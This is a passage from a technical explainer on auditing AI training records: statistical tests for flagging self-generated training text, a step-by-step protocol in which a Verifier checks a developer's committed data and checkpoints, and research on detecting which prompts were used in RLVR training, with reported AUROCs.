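The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false flag, here 5%, by the number of tests. A document is then flagged only if its p-value is at most one in 20 million, which in this example requires a gap so far below zero that few self-generated documents have one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The Verifier sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.1 \times k/N$, and flags the first $k$ documents. This procedure misses about a third of the self-generated documents, but an inspector could check the 710 flags in three or four weeks.

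That procedure needs accurate p-values of about 0.00007, and estimating them reliably would take many times more than 14,000 reference documents.

Longer documents help most, but they do not reduce the real differences between authors, which account for most of the spread in the example. They also do not help with pages whose expected gap is zero. The figure of 15 depends on the far tail of a normal distribution, which real documents may not follow.

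A Verifier that only has to judge the record as a whole can instead fail it when the share of flagged documents exceeds a set limit. Suppose it draws 10,000 documents at random, expects 100 false alarms from an honest record, and fails any record with more than 200 flags. If the false alarms are independent, their number has a standard deviation of about 10, so an honest record would almost never fail. A record that is 5% self-generated would produce about 590 flags. A record with well under 1% self-generated text would pass, which may be acceptable for a rule aimed at large violations.

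False alarms are often not independent. Visokay and colleagues found that they cluster by website, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. If the 10,000 documents came from 200 sites with 50 pages each, and flags within a site had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 33, and the limit would be only three standard deviations above the expected number. Sampling more sites, with fewer pages from each, reduces the problem. The right limit also depends on the measured false alarm rate. At a rate of 4.5%, an accurate record would produce about 450 flags and fail.

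A second test of a different kind can remove many false alarms. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram and Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. A second independent test with a 1% false alarm rate would leave about 100 of the 10,000 flags. The entropy gap and the rank test use the same probabilities, so their errors probably overlap more, and comparing the text with another model is a better second test.

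### The audit in order

An audit of the training record could run as follows.

1. The Prover commits to the data, the checkpoints and the labels that state where each text came from. In reinforcement learning it has to commit to each batch as it uses it. Choi and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that lets the Prover reveal one text and prove that it belongs to the committed set without revealing the others.
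2. The Verifier draws texts at random from every declared source and every stage of training. It does this only after the commitment, since a Prover that knew the sample in advance could clean up those texts alone. The Verifier can draw more heavily from small sources and reweight the results afterwards, as Visokay and colleagues did for the most widely linked websites.
3. It loads the checkpoint that preceded each text's first use and runs the text through it once, together with the prompt. This pass gives the surprisal, entropy, variance and rank of every token.
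4. It fits the temperature and any truncation for each file, recalculates the scores, and sets aside texts with too little variance for a verdict.
5. It scores the flagged texts under the Prover's other models and under a model of similar ability from another developer. A standard sorting routine should be about equally probable under all of them, while a rollout should be clearly more probable under the checkpoint.
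6. It sorts the flags. Some texts will repeat earlier parts of the record, and others will fit a sibling model better than the checkpoint. The Verifier applies its limit on the flagged share to the rest.
7. It asks the Prover for evidence of where the remaining texts came from, such as invoices, dated drafts, archived web pages, or the seeds and server logs for declared synthetic data. Including some unflagged texts in the request makes it harder for the Prover to work out the threshold.

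For the tutoring company's file, the last step might mean asking the company for the editing history of 50 solutions. A Prover can forge its own paperwork more easily than another company's records, so the Verifier should get the documents from the seller where possible.

Scoring 10,000 texts of 2,000 tokens each requires processing 20 million tokens. If scoring takes a third as much computation per token as training, this would add less than 0.1% to the computation of the 8.8-billion-token GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues, or about 0.4% if the Verifier also scored every text under four other models of the same size. The required sample does not grow with the run, so the share would be much smaller for a large model. The Verifier also has to load every checkpoint it uses and generate fresh samples for calibration, and generating takes more computation per token than scoring. Replaying parts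 of the run to confirm that the record is genuine would probably cost more than all of this, and so would the inspectors' time.

If two checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish the model from its siblings, the Verifier can ask the Prover to retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. Choi and colleagues proposed this for Verifiers that lack the hardware to replay a run, but it would also give the likelihood test a closer preceding checkpoint.

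The Verifier needs the weights and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues leave the question of how to protect them to later work but suggest, as Shavit does, using a cluster that both sides trust. The Prover would give the Verifier only hashes, the full files would never leave the cluster, and the likelihood test could report only the number of flags in each file. The later steps are harder to keep confidential, since inspectors cannot ask a tutoring company about a solution without revealing which solution they mean.

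### Evidence from the finished model

An inspector may have the finished model but no training record. Several research groups have tried to work out from the model alone which prompts its developer used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Much of this work aims to catch developers who trained on benchmark problems, which inflates their models' scores.

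Ordinary membership tests check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a text. They can work for supervised training, which repeatedly raises the probability of the same text. In RLVR, the data set contains only prompts and a way to check the answers. The model generates new solutions each time, so no fixed solution becomes steadily more probable. Once every response to a prompt is correct, the normalised reward in GRPO is zero and the prompt has almost no further effect on the weights.

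Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO Privacy Is at Risk*, gave ordinary membership tests the advantage of the reference solutions, but none reached an AUROC of 0.6. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after GRPO training on prompts that included 64 known benchmark problems. Membership tests are not very strong elsewhere either. Shi and colleagues ran 18 of them on data from every stage of OLMo 2's training, and the best had an average AUROC of 0.68.

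Liu and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour between the finished model and the public model from which its training started. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using GRPO and a variant called DAPO. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from each model and measured the gain in correct answers and the change in token probabilities. A classifier trained on prompts known to be in or out of the training data combined these measurements. It had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84 and identified 7% to 15% of the training prompts at a reported false alarm rate of 0.1%. The evaluation had only 508 prompts, so that rate means there were no false alarms, and the true rate could be several times higher.

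The method works when training has changed how the model handles a prompt. On prompts that the model always solved before and after training, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.55. False alarms came mostly from problems that the starting model already solved often and the trained model solved almost every time. Rewriting the responses with a small Llama model lowered the AUROC to between 0.55 and 0.67.

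**Similar solutions.** Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning makes a model's solutions to the same problem more alike, especially for problems it trained on. They sample 32 solutions to a prompt and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another, relative to their length. They then find each solution's distance to its nearest neighbour and average the ten smallest of these distances to get a score. A low score suggests that the model trained on the prompt. The method needs no token probabilities and no earlier version of the model.

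The test's average AUROC over eight models was 0.70. But for four publicly released models, the comparison problems came mostly from difficult competitions, while the training problems came from the models' own data sets. Harder problems might produce more varied solutions whether or not the model had seen them. In the four controlled experiments, where the researchers chose which problems to train on, the average was 0.68, ranging from 0.57 to 0.80.

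In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, published at ICLR 2026, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to solve a problem, showed it its own solution and asked for a different one. They then compared the entropy at each token of the two solutions. If the two sequences are similar, the model has probably settled on one way of solving the problem. To test the method, they added half of the problems from two competitions to a training set of 46,000 mathematics problems, and ran similar experiments with logic puzzles. The competitions have only 30 problems each, so an AUROC of 0.72 on one of them has a standard error of about 0.09.

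| Study | What the inspector needs | AUROC | Likelihood tests in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Probabilities from the model before and after training, and labelled prompts | 0.71–0.84 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Tao and colleagues | Probabilities from the finished model | 0.70 and 0.64 (averages for two models) | 0.42–0.59 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 responses per prompt | 0.70 (average for eight models) | 0.42–0.60 |

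Zhang and colleagues also tested the method of Tao and colleagues. On the two logic puzzles, with the same two starting models, Tao and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.66, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.50, no better than chance. Each group trained its own copies of the models, and the signal may depend on details of the training run. *LaRA* (2026) instead looks for traces in the model's internal layers, which requires the weights.

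These methods are too weak to show whether a model trained on any single prompt. If the scores are roughly normal, a test with an AUROC of 0.70 catches only about 6% of training prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. Pooling scores from many prompts helps, as it does for the likelihood test. With 100 exercises from the tutoring company's file and 100 comparable ones that the Prover never had, the average scores would differ by about five standard errors. But the two sets would have to be equally difficult. Shi and colleagues found that AUROCs changed by up to 0.42 when the texts a model had trained on and those it had not came from different distributions.

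A clear difference would still not prove that the Prover used reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model trained with supervised learning on solutions from a teacher that had been trained with RLVR, and their method recognised the prompts used in that supervised training with an AUROC of 0.76. If the tutors had written their solutions with such a teacher, the finished model might show the same convergence on the exercises, and the inspector would need the training record to find out which model generated them.
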